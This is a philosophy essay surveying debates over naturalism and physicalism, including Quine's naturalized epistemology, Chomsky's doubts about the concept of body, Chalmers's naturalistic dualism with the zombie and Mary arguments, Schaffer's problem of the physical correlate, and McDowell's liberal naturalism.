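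At first, Roy Wood Sellars preferred naturalism to materialism. In *Why naturalism and not materialism?* (1927), he treated materialism as a theory about what reality is made of, opposed to the view that reality is mental. He treated naturalism as the theory that nature is self-sufficient, opposed to supernaturalism.

By 1944 Sellars had changed his mind, and in *Is naturalism enough?* (1944) he answered no. Hook replied in the same issue of the *Journal of Philosophy* and asked whether Sellars's own position, physical realism, was sufficient. Sellars wanted a theory of what the mind is, but the naturalists around Dewey had offered a method. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Roy Wood Sellars (1880—1973)*, he held that there is one material reality, which people know in two ways. Physiologists know a person's brain activity by observing it from outside, and the person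 knows some of the same activity by being conscious.

This theory meets Sheldon's challenge more directly than Nagel's reply does, because it states how the pain and the brain are related. It also goes beyond a commitment to scientific method, since someone could trust the sciences completely and still think that Paul's pain is a separate effect of his brain activity. Sellars was right, then, that the method was not enough for what he wanted, but it is a separate question whether a naturalist has to want the same thing. Dewey did not, because he thought philosophers should work on particular problems as they came up.

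Jaegwon Kim returned to this period in *The American Origins of Philosophical Naturalism* (2003). He writes that if analytic philosophy has an ideology, it is undoubtedly naturalism, and that philosophers now try to "naturalize" knowledge, meaning, the mind and ethics. He treats the American debate as an immediate source of this trend.

An essay published by the Independent Institute, an American research organization, contrasts the "generous naturalism" of Dewey, Santayana and Hook with the narrower kind that largely replaced it once philosophers took up the identity of mind and brain. The narrower kind can still be consistent with the older naturalists' method. Place and Smart proposed the identity as a hypothesis for scientists to test, and someone who follows Nagel's method has to accept a well-supported hypothesis even if Nagel would have disliked it.

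### Quine: no philosophy before science

The Harvard philosopher W. V. Quine did more than anyone to make naturalism a view about philosophy itself. He defined it as the "abandonment of the goal of a first philosophy," meaning a philosophy that comes before the sciences and certifies their methods. Descartes had sought one by doubting everything he could, looking for something certain, and trying to show from it that people can trust their senses.

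Carnap attempted a modern version of the project before he wrote about psychology in physical language. He tried to translate statements about physical objects into statements about sensory experience. Quine argued that the translation could not work, because a single sentence usually has observable consequences only in combination with others. Suppose a physiologist predicts that Paul will feel pain when she touches a nerve, and Paul says he feels nothing. She could give up her theory of that nerve, but she could also suspect her instrument or doubt that Paul is telling the truth.

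In "Epistemology Naturalized" (1969), Quine proposed that philosophers stop trying to rebuild science from sensations and instead study how people actually get from the stimulation of their senses to a theory of the world. His proposal makes the theory of knowledge part of psychology.

An obvious objection is that using psychology to justify relying on science is circular. Quine answered that the circle matters only to someone who still hopes to derive science from something more certain. He liked Neurath's image of sailors who must rebuild their ship plank by plank at sea because they can never put it into dry dock.

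Melnyk argues for the same conclusion in *Naturalism As A Philosophical Paradigm*. Suppose philosophers must certify observation and induction before anyone may use them. If they do this by observing things, they are arguing in a circle. If they use reason alone, they cannot show that observation is reliable, because that is a contingent fact. They might instead try to show that it is reasonable to rely on observation whether or not it is reliable. But then being reasonable has no connection with getting at the truth, and it is hard to see why anyone should care about it. Melnyk concludes that people may start from the results of science without certifying them, as long as they are prepared to give them up.

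This leaves science open to criticism. Melnyk gives the example of skeptics who argue that if today's best theories are true, most past theories were false, so the methods that produced both are unreliable. These skeptics use the results of science against its methods, and a naturalist has to answer them.

Kim objected that the traditional question was whether our evidence justifies our beliefs, and that a psychologist who describes how the evidence causes the beliefs has not answered it. Psychologists can understand perfectly how a person came to believe something even when the person has no good reason to believe it. Quine later answered that a naturalist can treat rules of good reasoning as practical advice about how to predict successfully. This covers much of what scientists want from such rules, but it assumes that successful prediction is the aim.

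Quine was also a physicalist, but he did not derive physicalism from his definition of naturalism. He held that nothing in the world changes, not even a passing thought, without some change in microphysical states. He held this because physicists aim to cover every event. If they suspected that something had happened without any change in the states they describe, they would look for a way to supplement the theory. He regarded physicalism as part of our scientific picture, which could change, and he allowed that even telepathy remained a scientific option, though a very poor one. He also believed in sets, because physicists need mathematics.

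This may not make physicalism a finding. If physicists respond to every exception by extending physics, no discovery could count against the claim that physics covers everything. Quine's position is clearest when read as a report on how well this policy has worked so far.

Quine's example also counts against Sheldon's assumption that a strict believer in scientific method must leave out the mind. In *Real Naturalism*, published in the London Review of Books, Galen Strawson points out that Quine "never for a moment doubted or denied the existence of experience." Strawson complains that many self-described naturalists now do deny it, and he calls them "noturalists." But he also holds that metaphysical naturalism and physicalism are the same thing.

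### Melnyk: naturalism as a shared practice

Naturalists disagree about so much that one may ask whether they have anything in common. In *Deweyan Naturalism*, Kitcher thinks they probably all accept some minimal cluster of theses. Melnyk used to think that looking for a definition of naturalism was a waste of time, since he could state every thesis he cared about without the word. He now suggests that philosophers had been looking for the wrong thing, and that naturalism resembles what the historian of science Thomas Kuhn called a paradigm.

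For Kuhn, a paradigm is a set of commitments that a group of scientists share and that guide their daily work. They determine, for example, which problems the scientists think are worth solving and what kinds of solution they find promising. Melnyk concedes that naturalist philosophers agree much less than scientists in the same field do, but he suggests that shared commitments might still explain why they find it easier to talk to each other than to outsiders. He presents this as a conjecture in the psychology and sociology of philosophy, and offers no evidence that the commitments have this effect.

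The first commitment Melnyk lists is that everything is natural, which he defines in terms of acting for a reason. If Paul phones the dentist to get rid of the pain, his action is natural if a law explains either the action or the brain events that realize it. It is not natural if Paul's reason is the only possible explanation. By this definition, something made of ectoplasm could be natural if its behavior followed laws. But believers in poltergeists and miracles never claim that laws explain what poltergeists and gods do, and Melnyk suspects that "the thrill would be gone" if they did.

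Physicalism is a stronger claim than naturalism. If everything is physical, and laws explain everything physical, then everything is natural in Melnyk's sense. But there could be a "patchwork" world where biologists and psychologists discover their own laws, and physics is no more basic than the other sciences. Everything in that world would be natural, but not everything would be physical. So Melnyk says "naturalism" is "not just code" for "physicalism." He thinks physicalism is the best-supported version of naturalism, and that naturalists often adopt it as a working hypothesis. This would explain why an outsider like Sheldon could read a book by naturalists and see only materialism. The support is disputed, and Michael Rea argues that naturalists who rely on scientific method are not entitled to physicalism at all. Other philosophers say physicalism is an attitude, not a thesis.

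Melnyk adds three commitments about method. One is to count it against a theory, though not conclusively, if the theory conflicts with the claim that everything is natural. This is why naturalists try to "naturalize" meaning or knowledge. A philosopher who could explain how a brain state comes to be about Paris would not have to defend something that laws cannot explain.

Naturalists also think that scientific methods can in principle let us understand anything that we can understand at all, unless it is causally cut off from us. Melnyk does not say that only these methods work, so a naturalist can learn things from novels.

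Finally, naturalists deny that anyone can gain philosophical knowledge by reason alone. Melnyk thinks this would change philosophers' habits very little. They can still think in armchairs, because they already have a lot of everyday knowledge and can read about the rest, and they can still use imaginary cases if they treat their reactions as fallible evidence. Logic and mathematics are harder for naturalists to account for. Melnyk admits that his reasons for denying philosophical knowledge by reason alone may also apply to them, and Verhaegh reports that Nagel was already struggling with this in 1935, when he called a naturalist account of both "still but a hope rather than an achievement." Quine answered that logic and mathematics belong to the body of theory that experience tests as a whole, and that people hardly ever revise them because a revision would disturb nearly everything else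 they believe.

Nagel derives his view of nature from the method, while Melnyk derives the commitments about method from the claim that everything is natural. Melnyk's order explains why scientific methods should work so widely, namely because nothing in the world is of a kind they cannot handle. But he also says that the claim that everything is natural rests on empirical evidence, such as scientists' success in explaining weather and disease without appealing to anyone's purposes. So a naturalist has to trust observation and experiment before having any reason to believe that everything is natural. Nagel and Quine are therefore right that trust in the method comes first, and Melnyk's claim supports only the further confidence that the same methods will work on what scientists have not yet explained.

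### Chomsky on the missing concept of body

The linguist Noam Chomsky is a naturalist about method, but he thinks physicalism is not even a clear hypothesis. He argued for this in papers from the 1990s, collected in *New Horizons in the Study of Language and Mind* (2000).

Chomsky holds that people should study the mind as they study anything else, by building explanatory theories and trying to connect them with other theories. For example, English speakers know that in "John is eager to please" John does the pleasing, and that in "John is easy to please" someone else pleases John. A linguist can explain this by proposing rules that speakers follow without being aware of them. If the explanation is good, the linguist has the same grounds for believing in the rules as a chemist has for believing in a molecular structure. Chomsky uses the term "methodological dualism" for the habit of demanding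 more from theories of the mind than from other theories.

One such demand is that linguists show how the rules are physical. Chomsky objects that nobody knows what this means. Descartes had a definite idea of bodies as things that take up space and affect one another by contact, like the parts of a clock. He thought no machine of this kind could use language as freely and appropriately as people do, so he inferred that there must be a second kind of substance. Chomsky regards this as ordinary scientific reasoning that turned out to be mistaken.

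Newton's theory of gravity refuted Descartes's account of bodies. According to Newton's theory, the sun and the planets attract each other across empty space, which Descartes thought bodies could not do. Newton himself found this absurd. Scientists eventually accepted gravity because the theory worked, and they stopped asking whether it fitted an earlier idea of what bodies can do. Chomsky argues that "body" has had no fixed meaning since then, and that whatever scientists discover and manage to understand becomes part of the physical world. He concludes that Newton refuted Descartes's account of the body but left his account of the mind intact, which is the reverse of what philosophers often say.

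Dewey had made a similar point about "matter" in 1943, but Chomsky draws a stronger conclusion from it. Dewey thought the old contrast between matter and spirit had lapsed, whereas Chomsky thinks that without a definite concept of body no one can even state the mind–body problem, let alone solve it by showing that the mind is physical.

Chomsky also argues from the history of chemistry. In the nineteenth century chemists had successful theories of how atoms combine, but no one could derive these theories from physics. Some scientists concluded that the chemists' atoms and bonds were only convenient fictions. Physicists and chemists connected the two subjects only in the twentieth century, after quantum theory had changed physics. The chemists had been right to carry on without waiting, and Chomsky thinks that linguists and psychologists are in the same position now. Neuroscience, rather than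 their theories, may have to change before the two can be connected.

This leaves the physicalist with a dilemma. If the physicalist project is to find good theories of the mind and connect them with the other sciences, it is simply science, and the name misleadingly suggests that someone has decided in advance what the theories may contain. If the project is instead for philosophers to judge theories of the mind by a standard of the physical that does not come from the sciences, it is illegitimate, since no one would accept such a standard in any other field. Physicists who had insisted that bodies act on each other only by contact, for example, would have had to reject gravity.

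The dilemma has force because physicalists claim the support of science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that physicalism is unusual among metaphysical doctrines in its association with the sciences, and with physics in particular. A physicalist who defended a standard that scientists do not use would lose the support of science.

One reply is that the word "physical" can change its meaning in an orderly way. Physicists introduced gravity, and later electric charge and fields, to explain how things move and change. Someone could call anything of this sort physical and then ask whether pain is physical in that sense, which is a real question that does not depend on Descartes's idea of body. But the physicalist now has to defend a definition of "physical," and the history of physics gives Chomsky some reason to expect that it will need changing.

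Stoljar replies that the dilemma itself overlooks a third possibility, that philosophers of mind are asking whether naturalistic inquiry, however far it went, could account for everything about the mind. They are not trying to add another theory of pain to those of the physiologists, or to tell physiologists which theories to accept. One question they ask is whether a scientist who knew every physical fact about pain would know what it feels like. She could not answer this question just by continuing her research.

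Chomsky accepts that human minds, like those of other animals, can solve some problems and not others. A rat can learn many mazes, but not one where it has to turn at every prime number, and some questions about the world may be equally hopeless for us. He regards these limits as a matter of human biology, and so as a subject for science. Stoljar's question is different, because a problem that defeats human scientists might still be solved by more intelligent scientists using the same methods. Philosophers who doubt that science can account for the feeling of pain usually mean that greater intelligence would not help.

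Stoljar's reply therefore shows that Chomsky's dilemma leaves out a legitimate question, but it only partly helps the physicalist. The question is what scientific inquiry can account for, and anyone can ask it without using the word "physical." If scientific inquiry could not account for pain, that would not prove that pain is nonphysical, because an a posteriori physicalist already accepts that no one could deduce Paul's pain from a description of his brain. And if scientists could account for pain only by adding new laws about experience, the method would have succeeded but physicalism would be false.

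## Naturalistic dualism: consciousness with its own laws of nature

Chalmers thinks scientists are in this position. His naturalistic dualism implies that a complete science would include laws connecting experience with the physical. Before he can posit these laws, he has to argue that physicalism is false.

Chalmers uses "consciousness" to mean experience, the fact that there is something it is like to have a toothache or see a vivid green. He contrasts experience with abilities such as telling things apart, reporting one's own states and controlling one's behavior. Scientists can explain such an ability by finding a brain mechanism that performs it, and Chalmers calls the task of explaining these abilities the "easy problems" of consciousness. The "hard problem" is to explain why experience accompanies these mechanisms at all.

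### The zombie argument

In this debate, a zombie is a creature that is physically identical to a conscious being but has no experience. Paul's zombie twin would have a brain in state B, hold his jaw and phone the dentist, but nothing would hurt. Chalmers argues from three premises:

1. Zombies are conceivable.
2. If zombies are conceivable, they are metaphysically possible.
3. If zombies are metaphysically possible, consciousness is nonphysical.

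"Conceivable" here means that the description of a zombie contains no contradiction, however carefully one thinks it through. Chalmers thinks the laws of our world rule zombies out. But because physicalism is a claim of metaphysical necessity, one possible world with all our physical facts and no experience would refute it. The dispute is therefore over whether zombies are conceivable and whether conceivability shows possibility.

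Descartes gave a similar argument. He could imagine his mind existing without his body, so he concluded that they were two things. The usual objection is that people can also imagine that the morning star is not the evening star, although both are Venus. Chalmers answers that his own argument is not about identity, because if all the physical facts could hold without the facts about experience, then the physical facts leave something out.

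The main reply comes from a posteriori physicalists, who accept that zombies are conceivable but deny that they are possible. They point to Kripke's example of water and H2O.

Chalmers thinks the water example supports him. Someone who conceives that water is not H2O is conceiving of a world where some other liquid, XYZ, fills the lakes. That world is possible, and the only mistake is to call its liquid "water." So if zombies are like water, there must be a possible world that people misdescribe when they call its inhabitants zombies. Kripke had argued that people cannot be wrong that these inhabitants lack pain. A liquid can look and taste like water without being water, but anything that feels like pain is pain. People could still be wrong to call the world physically identical to ours, if physicists describe only what matter does and the zombie world lacks some hidden nature that our matter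 has. Chalmers treats that possibility, Russellian monism, as a separate view, much more radical than ordinary physicalism.

Otherwise, the physicalist has to say that a zombie world is impossible even though people conceive of it correctly. Chalmers calls such impossibilities "strong necessities" and argues that there are no other examples. In his view, physicalists who declare an unexplained link between brain states and experience to be an identity do something "more akin to theft than to honest toil," because everywhere else in science an unexplained basic connection counts as a law.

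Some physicalists accept that consciousness is a special case and try to explain why. Brian Loar, for example, argued that people recognize their own experiences directly, as "that sort of thing," rather than by a description. If someone thinks of the same state both in this way and as a pattern of nerve activity, reasoning alone might never connect the two thoughts. Chalmers replies that in other cases where scientists identify something people recognize directly with something theoretical, the thing has an appearance that it could have lacked. Pain has no such appearance, so he sees no reason to expect an identification to work for pain.

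I think Loar's suggestion is the physicalist's best option. If he is right, zombies would seem conceivable even if physicalism were true, so their conceivability is weak evidence against physicalism. But his suggestion gives no positive reason to identify pain with state B.

Other physicalists deny that zombies are conceivable. Daniel Dennett compares believers in the hard problem with the vitalists, who thought that physical processes could not account for life. Chalmers answers that vitalists doubted whether a physical mechanism could grow, adapt and reproduce, and that nothing else needed explaining once biologists showed how it could. In Paul's case, a full account of how he comes to hold his jaw and phone the dentist seems to leave out his pain. Dennett has to show that this appearance is mistaken, and the comparison with vitalism does not do that.

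### Mary and the color red

Frank Jackson, who later gave up the argument and became a physicalist, proposed a different thought experiment in 1982. Mary is a brilliant scientist who has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room, and who knows every physical fact about color vision. She leaves the room and sees something red. Chalmers mentions a real scientist in a similar position, the Norwegian Knut Nordby, who studied the physiology of color vision and had no color vision himself. Jackson argued:

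1. Before she leaves the room, Mary knows all the physical facts.
2. Before she leaves the room, Mary does not know all the facts, because she does not know what it is like to see red.
3. So the physical facts are not all the facts.

Lack of contact with red doesn't fully explain why Mary can't work out what seeing it is like. Gertler points out that if Mary had never come across an ice cube but knew enough about molecules, she could work out that it would keep its shape in a glass. The knowledge argument and the zombie argument both assume that there are no brute necessities, which means that if the physical facts made it necessary for seeing red to feel the way it does, a perfect reasoner could deduce this from them.

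The most popular physicalist reply is that Mary learns an old fact in a new way. Someone can know that Superman flies without knowing that Clark Kent flies, although they are the same man. Chalmers (1996), in *The Conscious Mind*, objects that this person doesn't know a further fact, that one individual both wears a cape and works for the *Daily Planet*. If Mary's case is the same, she must also learn a further fact, which can't be physical because she already knew all the physical ones. A physicalist can follow Loar and say that Mary's new concept picks out the brain state directly, without any further fact. But then the link between the two concepts is again one that no reasoner could have worked out, so this reply is only as good as the corresponding reply to the zombie argument.

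David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow held that Mary learns no facts but gains an ability, such as the ability to imagine red or recognize it on sight, much as people do when they learn to ride a bicycle. Chalmers regards this as the most coherent option for a physicalist, but he doesn't find it believable. Loar noticed that Mary can use what she has learned as a premise, which people don't do with the ability to ride a bicycle. She can reason that if seeing red is like this and seeing blue is like that, then seeing purple is probably like something in between.

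A physicalist can also doubt whether anyone knows what Mary would know. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes the physics we have from ideal physics, the theory that is true of our world. Someone who knew everything today's scientists know about color vision might still not know what blue looks like, but it is much harder to say what a master of ideal physics would know. Chalmers answers that physicists describe things by their structure and how they change, and that any new theory would add more structure and change. Gertler adds that ignorance about future physics should make physicalists less confident that its terms will cover everything.

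### Experience as a basic feature of the world

Physicists take a few features of the world as basic, such as mass, charge and space-time, along with the laws that relate them, and explain other things in terms of these. Chalmers argues that experience does not follow from these features and laws, and he proposes adding it to the list of basic features. He leaves open whether the new basic features are experiences or simpler properties that together yield experience.

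Chalmers holds that new basic features should come with new basic laws, which he calls psychophysical laws. One of them might connect Paul's state B with his pain. In the 1996 version of the theory, these laws add to the physical laws without changing them. Physical events still have sufficient physical causes, and experience arises alongside them, which makes it hard to see how pain could cause anything. Chalmers has since taken seriously the possibility that the laws run in both directions, so that experience also affects physical events.

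Naturalistic dualism is a form of property dualism, so Chalmers is not proposing that Paul has a soul. He suspects that many self-described materialists already agree with him, because they say the mind "arises from" the brain. Nobody says that learning arises from the brain, because learning is simply something the brain does.

John Searle agrees with Chalmers that the brain causes consciousness and that zombies are logically possible, but he denies that this is dualism, because H2O molecules also cause liquidity and nobody is a dualist about liquidity. Chalmers replies that any water with the same molecules doing the same things would have to be liquid, so the molecules make up the liquidity rather than cause it. If zombies are possible, a person's nerve cells don't make up their pain in this way.

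Chalmers also expects the laws to be simple, because the basic laws of physics are. He argues that two systems with the same functional organization would have the same sort of experience, whatever they were made of. If so, the laws connect pain with how the parts of a system work together, not with nerve cells as such. *Naturalistic dualism* (Chalmers, 2017) relies on a principle Chalmers calls structural coherence, a correspondence between the structure of a person's experience and the structure of the information the person can use and report. For example, orange looks more like red than like blue, and people's ability to tell these colors apart follows the same pattern. If this correspondence holds, scientists could learn a good deal about experience indirectly, by studying physical processes.

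Chalmers compares this step with the history of electromagnetism. In the nineteenth century, physicists tried and failed to explain electrical and magnetic phenomena by mechanical principles. James Clerk Maxwell introduced new basic laws, and physicists accepted charge as a basic feature of the world without coming to believe in the supernatural. Chalmers thinks scientists can accept experience in the same way.

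The comparison works as a defense of Chalmers's right to call himself a naturalist, but the two additions had very different support. Magnets visibly move iron, and physicists who knew only mechanics could not account for the movement. If Chalmers's laws leave physics unchanged, then Paul's jaw, tongue and telephone hand move exactly as the physical laws predict, and no measurement of them would reveal a gap.

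William Lycan, a materialist critic, presses this point in a different form in *Recent Naturalistic Dualisms* (2007). He complains that dualists are asking physicists to add something to physics that none of their own data require, as a favor to philosophers. Chalmers does not quite ask for this, because he says that physicists don't need to include experience in their theories and that psychophysical laws would be laws of nature but not laws of physics. The evidence for these laws then has to come from people's knowledge of their own experience, and a naturalist has to decide whether that is scientific evidence.

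### Gertler's defense

Gertler argues that this kind of dualism is naturalistic in both its ontology and its method. Naturalistic dualists regard experience as part of the natural world, presumably produced by evolution and related to the physical by laws of nature. They can also agree with physicalists that empirical science will one day explain everything concrete. They deny only that physical science will do so, because physical scientists explain things by the structure and behavior of their parts.

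She illustrates the difference with a séance. Suppose a law guaranteed that lighting candles and reciting certain words would bring spirits into a room. The spirits would depend on physical events but would not be physical.

The example shows that Gertler needs to define "natural" as whatever obeys laws, which makes both Paul's pain and her spirits natural. Philosophers who, like Strawson, take "natural" to mean "physical" will not accept that obeying laws is enough to make either one natural, but they would be settling the question by definition. Her case is stronger for pain than for spirits because nobody disputes that pain exists or that living things have it.

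She rejects the common picture in which physicalists follow the data while dualists rely on intuition. Suppose neuroscientists examined every creature in the world and found state B when, and only when, there was pain. A dualist who believes in psychophysical laws would have predicted the same result. Observation can show what happens in the actual world, but physicalists need further reasoning to support their claim that B could not occur without pain in any possible world.

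Physicalists often appeal to simplicity, since their view needs fewer basic kinds of thing and fewer basic laws. Gertler replies that simplicity helps only in choosing between theories that fit the data equally well, and that Mary and the zombies are supposed to show that physicalism doesn't fit all the data. She also doubts that simpler theories are more likely to be true. Defenders of simplicity might point to the success of the sciences, where people prefer simple theories. But Michael Huemer, whom she cites, says this is circular, because people infer that successful theories are true on the ground that their truth is the simplest explanation of their success.

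She is right that a correlation cannot settle the matter, but I am less sure she is right about simplicity. A methodological naturalist is supposed to reason as scientists do, and scientists prefer the simpler of two theories when the data fit both. So anyone unconvinced by the Mary and zombie arguments still has a naturalist's reason to prefer physicalism.

### Can a science rely on introspection?

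The evidence that physicalism supposedly cannot accommodate comes from introspection, a person's attention to their own experience. On one common view, introspection has no place in science. Gertler, following Alvin Goldman, counts a method as objective if different researchers could use it on the same phenomenon and get the same result. A second dentist can repeat the X-ray of Paul's tooth, but nobody else can feel his toothache, so introspection is not objective in this sense.

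Even an apparent exception is doubtful. Krista and Tatiana Hogan, twins born in 2006, are joined at the head, and both reportedly feel it when someone tickles one of them. But each might be feeling her own tickle rather than sharing one.

Scientists nevertheless routinely rely on what people say about their experience. Psychologists ask subjects what they see, and researchers testing a painkiller ask patients how much it hurts. A naturalist can approve of this without accepting anything private, because Paul's words "it's throbbing" are as public as his X-ray. Dennett bases his theory of consciousness on such reports and treats them as the thing to be explained, whereas a dualist thinks the throbbing itself also needs explaining.

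Gertler argues that researchers cannot do without introspection, even if they might one day stop asking subjects questions. A scanner may eventually reveal that someone is feeling a tickle, but only because earlier subjects noticed and reported their tickles while researchers recorded their brain activity. And a researcher who had never felt a tickle would not understand what she had detected. Most physicalists think that this reliance on introspection is temporary. They can add that nobody has to photosynthesize to understand photosynthesis, so dualists are making an exception for consciousness, which dualists accept.

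The rule that methods must be objective is useful because it keeps mystical visions out of science. Having to let them back in would be a serious problem for Gertler, but I don't think she has to. A woman who has a vision of an angel has introspective evidence of what the vision was like, but not that an angel was there. Researchers can also check introspective reports to some extent by giving many people the same stimulus and comparing their answers. So a science that uses first-person reports can still gather data, systematize them and test the results, as researchers on pain already do.

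It is harder to say whether such a science could state everything the dualist wants to include. Lycan observes that the knowledge argument does not depend on which science Mary has studied. She could know all of chemistry, neuroscience and quantum mechanics, and all that matters is that she learned it in the public language of some science. Lycan thinks the argument fails, but he concludes that if it succeeded, it would defeat wider forms of scientific naturalism along with classical materialism. It would also answer the question Stoljar raised against Chomsky, by showing that naturalistic inquiry could not account for everything about the mind.

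Chalmers's argument against physicalism also seems to apply to his own theory. Suppose Mary, still in her room, reads a finished book of psychophysical laws. It tells her that a certain brain state goes with a certain experience, which resembles the experience of orange and differs from that of blue. She still doesn't know what it is like to see red, so Chalmers's completed science seems to leave something out too.

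A dualist can answer that the book states all the facts but that Mary cannot fully understand some of its words until she has seen colors. This fits Gertler's claim that a *purely objective* science cannot give a full account of consciousness. A science that includes first-person observation might. So the knowledge argument, if sound, defeats methodological naturalism only for those who require that any competent researcher be able to learn the whole of science from public sources. This requirement is strict but familiar, and a follower of Nagel might say that Gertler has kept the word "scientific" by loosening its meaning. Chalmers is more cautious than Gertler. He calls consciousness a proper subject for science but says it "is not open to investigation by the usual scientific methods."

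### Schaffer's problem of the physical correlate

Even a naturalist who is happy with introspection may have doubts about the laws themselves. Schaffer (2020), in *Naturalistic Dualism and the Problem of the Physical Correlate*, asks what a fundamental psychophysical law would look like when written out. He uses this schema:

F-law: (∀x) (Physical correlate x → Mental property x)

It reads "it is a fundamental law that anything in such-and-such a physical state has such-and-such a mental property." A traditional example is that anything with C-fiber firing has pain. C-fibers are nerve fibers that signal injury to the spinal cord, and philosophers use them as a stand-in for whatever the real correlate of pain may be. Schaffer accepts the mental term on the right side, since objecting to it would beg the question against the dualist. His question is what can go on the left, and he argues that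 it has to meet two constraints:

- *Sufficiently natural*: it must be basic enough for a fundamental law. This excludes higher-level properties, such as being alive, and "disjunctive" properties that amount to a long list of unlike alternatives.
- *Humanly correlated*: it must go along with the experiences that human beings actually have.

A human correlate is required because human beings are the reason for positing these laws. A law about the experiences of electrons would not help explain why Paul's tooth hurts when his brain is in state B.

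The other constraint comes from the fundamental laws of physics, which relate things like force, mass and charge. Schaffer argues that physicists don't tolerate higher-level notions in these laws. John von Neumann formulated quantum mechanics so that the state of a system changes in a special way whenever a "measurement" takes place. Many physicists and philosophers now reject this formulation because they think measurement is not the kind of thing a fundamental law could mention.

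C-fiber firing fails this test because a nerve cell is an enormous and complicated arrangement of particles. The dualist could try to leave out nerve cells and mention only particles. But no two people in pain, and no two moments in one person's pain, involve quite the same arrangement, so the law would become:

F-law: (∀x) ((Arrangement 1 x ∨ Arrangement 2 x ∨ Arrangement 3 x ∨ …) → Pain x)

The left side is now a vast list of alternatives that have nothing in common at the level of particles. Schaffer concludes that nothing meets both constraints. Fundamental physical properties belong to particles, or perhaps to the universe as a whole, whereas human beings are between the two.

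Smart's 1959 objection also weakens the comparison with electromagnetism. He expected scientists to discover new basic laws, but thought these would "relate simple constituents" of matter, as the laws of electricity do, rather than billions of neurons. Chalmers cannot easily dismiss this objection, because he also appeals to physics when he predicts that the psychophysical laws will be simple. He wrote in 1996 that it would be odd if fundamental laws connected complex functional organizations to experiences.

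Schaffer considers four ways out. The most direct is to let fundamental laws mention higher-level or disjunctive properties. A dualist might say all the known fundamental laws come from physics, so they are a poor guide to laws of another kind. Schaffer thinks this gives up the claim to a scientifically respectable dualism. I think someone already convinced by the zombie argument could at least take this option, although they would have to give up Chalmers's reason for expecting simple laws.

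Another option is to replace the long list with a separate law for each arrangement of particles. Each law would have an acceptable left side, but there would be an immense number of them, and it would be a coincidence that they all led to pain.

A dualist could also suppose that particles have a simple form of experience, which a law connects with, say, their charge. The dualist must then explain how the experiences of particles give rise to Paul's toothache. If this takes further fundamental laws, those laws will have complicated combinations of particle experiences on their left sides, and the problem returns. If the experiences of particles necessitate Paul's pain without any further law, a physicalist can ask why state B could not necessitate it in the same way.

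If the dualist's new properties occur only where there are brains, Lycan asks, "Are the new entities and principles just shy?" It would be strange for something basic to occur only inside animals' heads. If the properties occur everywhere, the dualist is a panpsychist, someone who believes that mind is present throughout nature.

The last way out is to treat information as the basic stuff of physics and connect experience with it. Chalmers explored this idea in 1996, and the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi has since developed integrated information theory, on which the amount and kind of a system's consciousness correspond to how it integrates information. Schaffer replies that the simplest item in such a physics would be a single bit, whereas Tononi's measures describe large, complicated patterns of bits that different physical systems can share. These patterns are no more suitable for a fundamental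 law than C-fiber firing is.

David Bourget has suggested that dualists drop the laws. In his "random theory," each physical property is paired at random with some experience when it first appears in the universe, and the pairing lasts forever. Schaffer asks what could keep the pairings in place without a law. The proposal also doesn't help a naturalist like Chalmers, who calls his dualism naturalistic partly because everything in it follows from basic laws.

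Schaffer himself prefers grounding physicalism, on which Paul is in pain in virtue of being in state B. Grounding can connect one high-level state with another, as when a creature is alive in virtue of its chemistry, so a grounding principle can have nerve cells on its left side. But he admits that his view shares another problem with dualism, because it also needs general principles connecting brain states with experiences. Chalmers has said that the basic laws of physics should fit on a T-shirt and that the laws of consciousness should too, but nobody knows how to state these connections that briefly. The principles would have to cover every kind of experience, and Robert Adams doubted that any single order places the taste of anise between blue and the smell of hydrogen sulfide.

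In earlier papers Schaffer had also argued that explanatory gaps are everywhere, so the gap between brains and experience is nothing special. Rabin (2019) replies in *Grounding the Gaps or Bumping the Rug?* that even on Schaffer's picture, there is still a gap between consciousness and the physical that other cases do not share. If Rabin is right, the grounding physicalist can put state B on the left side of the principle for pain, but still cannot explain why pain, rather than some other feeling or none, belongs on the right.

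## Liberal naturalism: nature includes more than natural science describes

Liberal naturalists reject the supernatural, as other naturalists do, but deny that the natural sciences describe everything in nature. Chalmers adds laws to his account of nature, whereas liberal naturalists think that people can understand some of nature without finding laws.

Liberal naturalists' usual example is acting for a reason. Paul phones the dentist because his tooth hurts and dentists treat toothache. Melnyk would require a law underlying the call, but liberal naturalists see nothing suspicious in the call even if its only explanation is Paul's reason.

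### McDowell and second nature

The best-known case for this view is John McDowell's *Mind and World* (1994). McDowell takes the phrase "space of reasons" from Wilfrid Sellars. Putting an action or belief in this space means understanding it through the considerations for and against it. Scientists understand things differently, for instance by showing that they follow from a general law, and McDowell calls what they understand this way the "realm of law."

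Many philosophers equate nature with the realm of law. *Human Nature?*, Wright's (1996) review of McDowell's book, describes the choice this leaves them about meaning and reasons. They can deny that these are real, try to redescribe them in scientific terms (which McDowell calls bald naturalism), or put reasons outside nature altogether (which he calls rampant platonism). McDowell thinks equating nature with the realm of law is the mistake that forces this choice.

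He also thinks the equation makes it hard to see how anyone can think about the world. Suppose the dentist looks into Paul's mouth and comes to believe that he has a cavity. McDowell holds that only something with content, such as *that there is a cavity*, can be a reason for a belief. If her experience is only an effect of light on her nerves, it has no content, so it can cause her belief but not justify it. A hypnotist could also cause this belief, and then she would have an excuse for it but no reason. Davidson concluded that only another belief can justify a belief. McDowell objects that beliefs would then not answer to experience. He proposes instead that her experience already has content. She sees that there is a cavity, and then judges exactly that.

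Such an experience requires concepts, which people acquire by learning a language. McDowell calls the result a second nature, a way of being acquired through something like training. Dogs can have one too, since they can learn to roll over on command until it becomes second nature. Learning a language is special because it enables children to respond to reasons, but it is as normal a part of growing up as puberty. In *Reason and Nature* (Willaschek 2000), McDowell says that the idea of the natural needs no unity beyond its contrast with "the spooky or the occult."

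Ho (2013), in *Naturalism and the Space of Reasons in Mind and World*, sets out two common criticisms of McDowell. The first is that he does not explain how a creature that starts life in the realm of law comes to respond to reasons. A newborn reacts to the sound of its mother's voice but not to what she means. If it had to grasp meanings before it could learn any, it would have to be born responding to reasons, which McDowell denies. The second is that he keeps the old division between reason and nature and merely calls both sides natural.

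McDowell declines to supply the missing theory because he thinks people treat a purely scientific naturalism as the default only out of prejudice. Ho argues on his behalf that the realm of law is part of the space of reasons, since otherwise physicists' beliefs could not be answerable to it. This requires a wide sense of "space of reasons" that includes planets, although their movements mean nothing. Ho's reading avoids the charge of dualism but, as Ho admits, still doesn't explain how infants learn.

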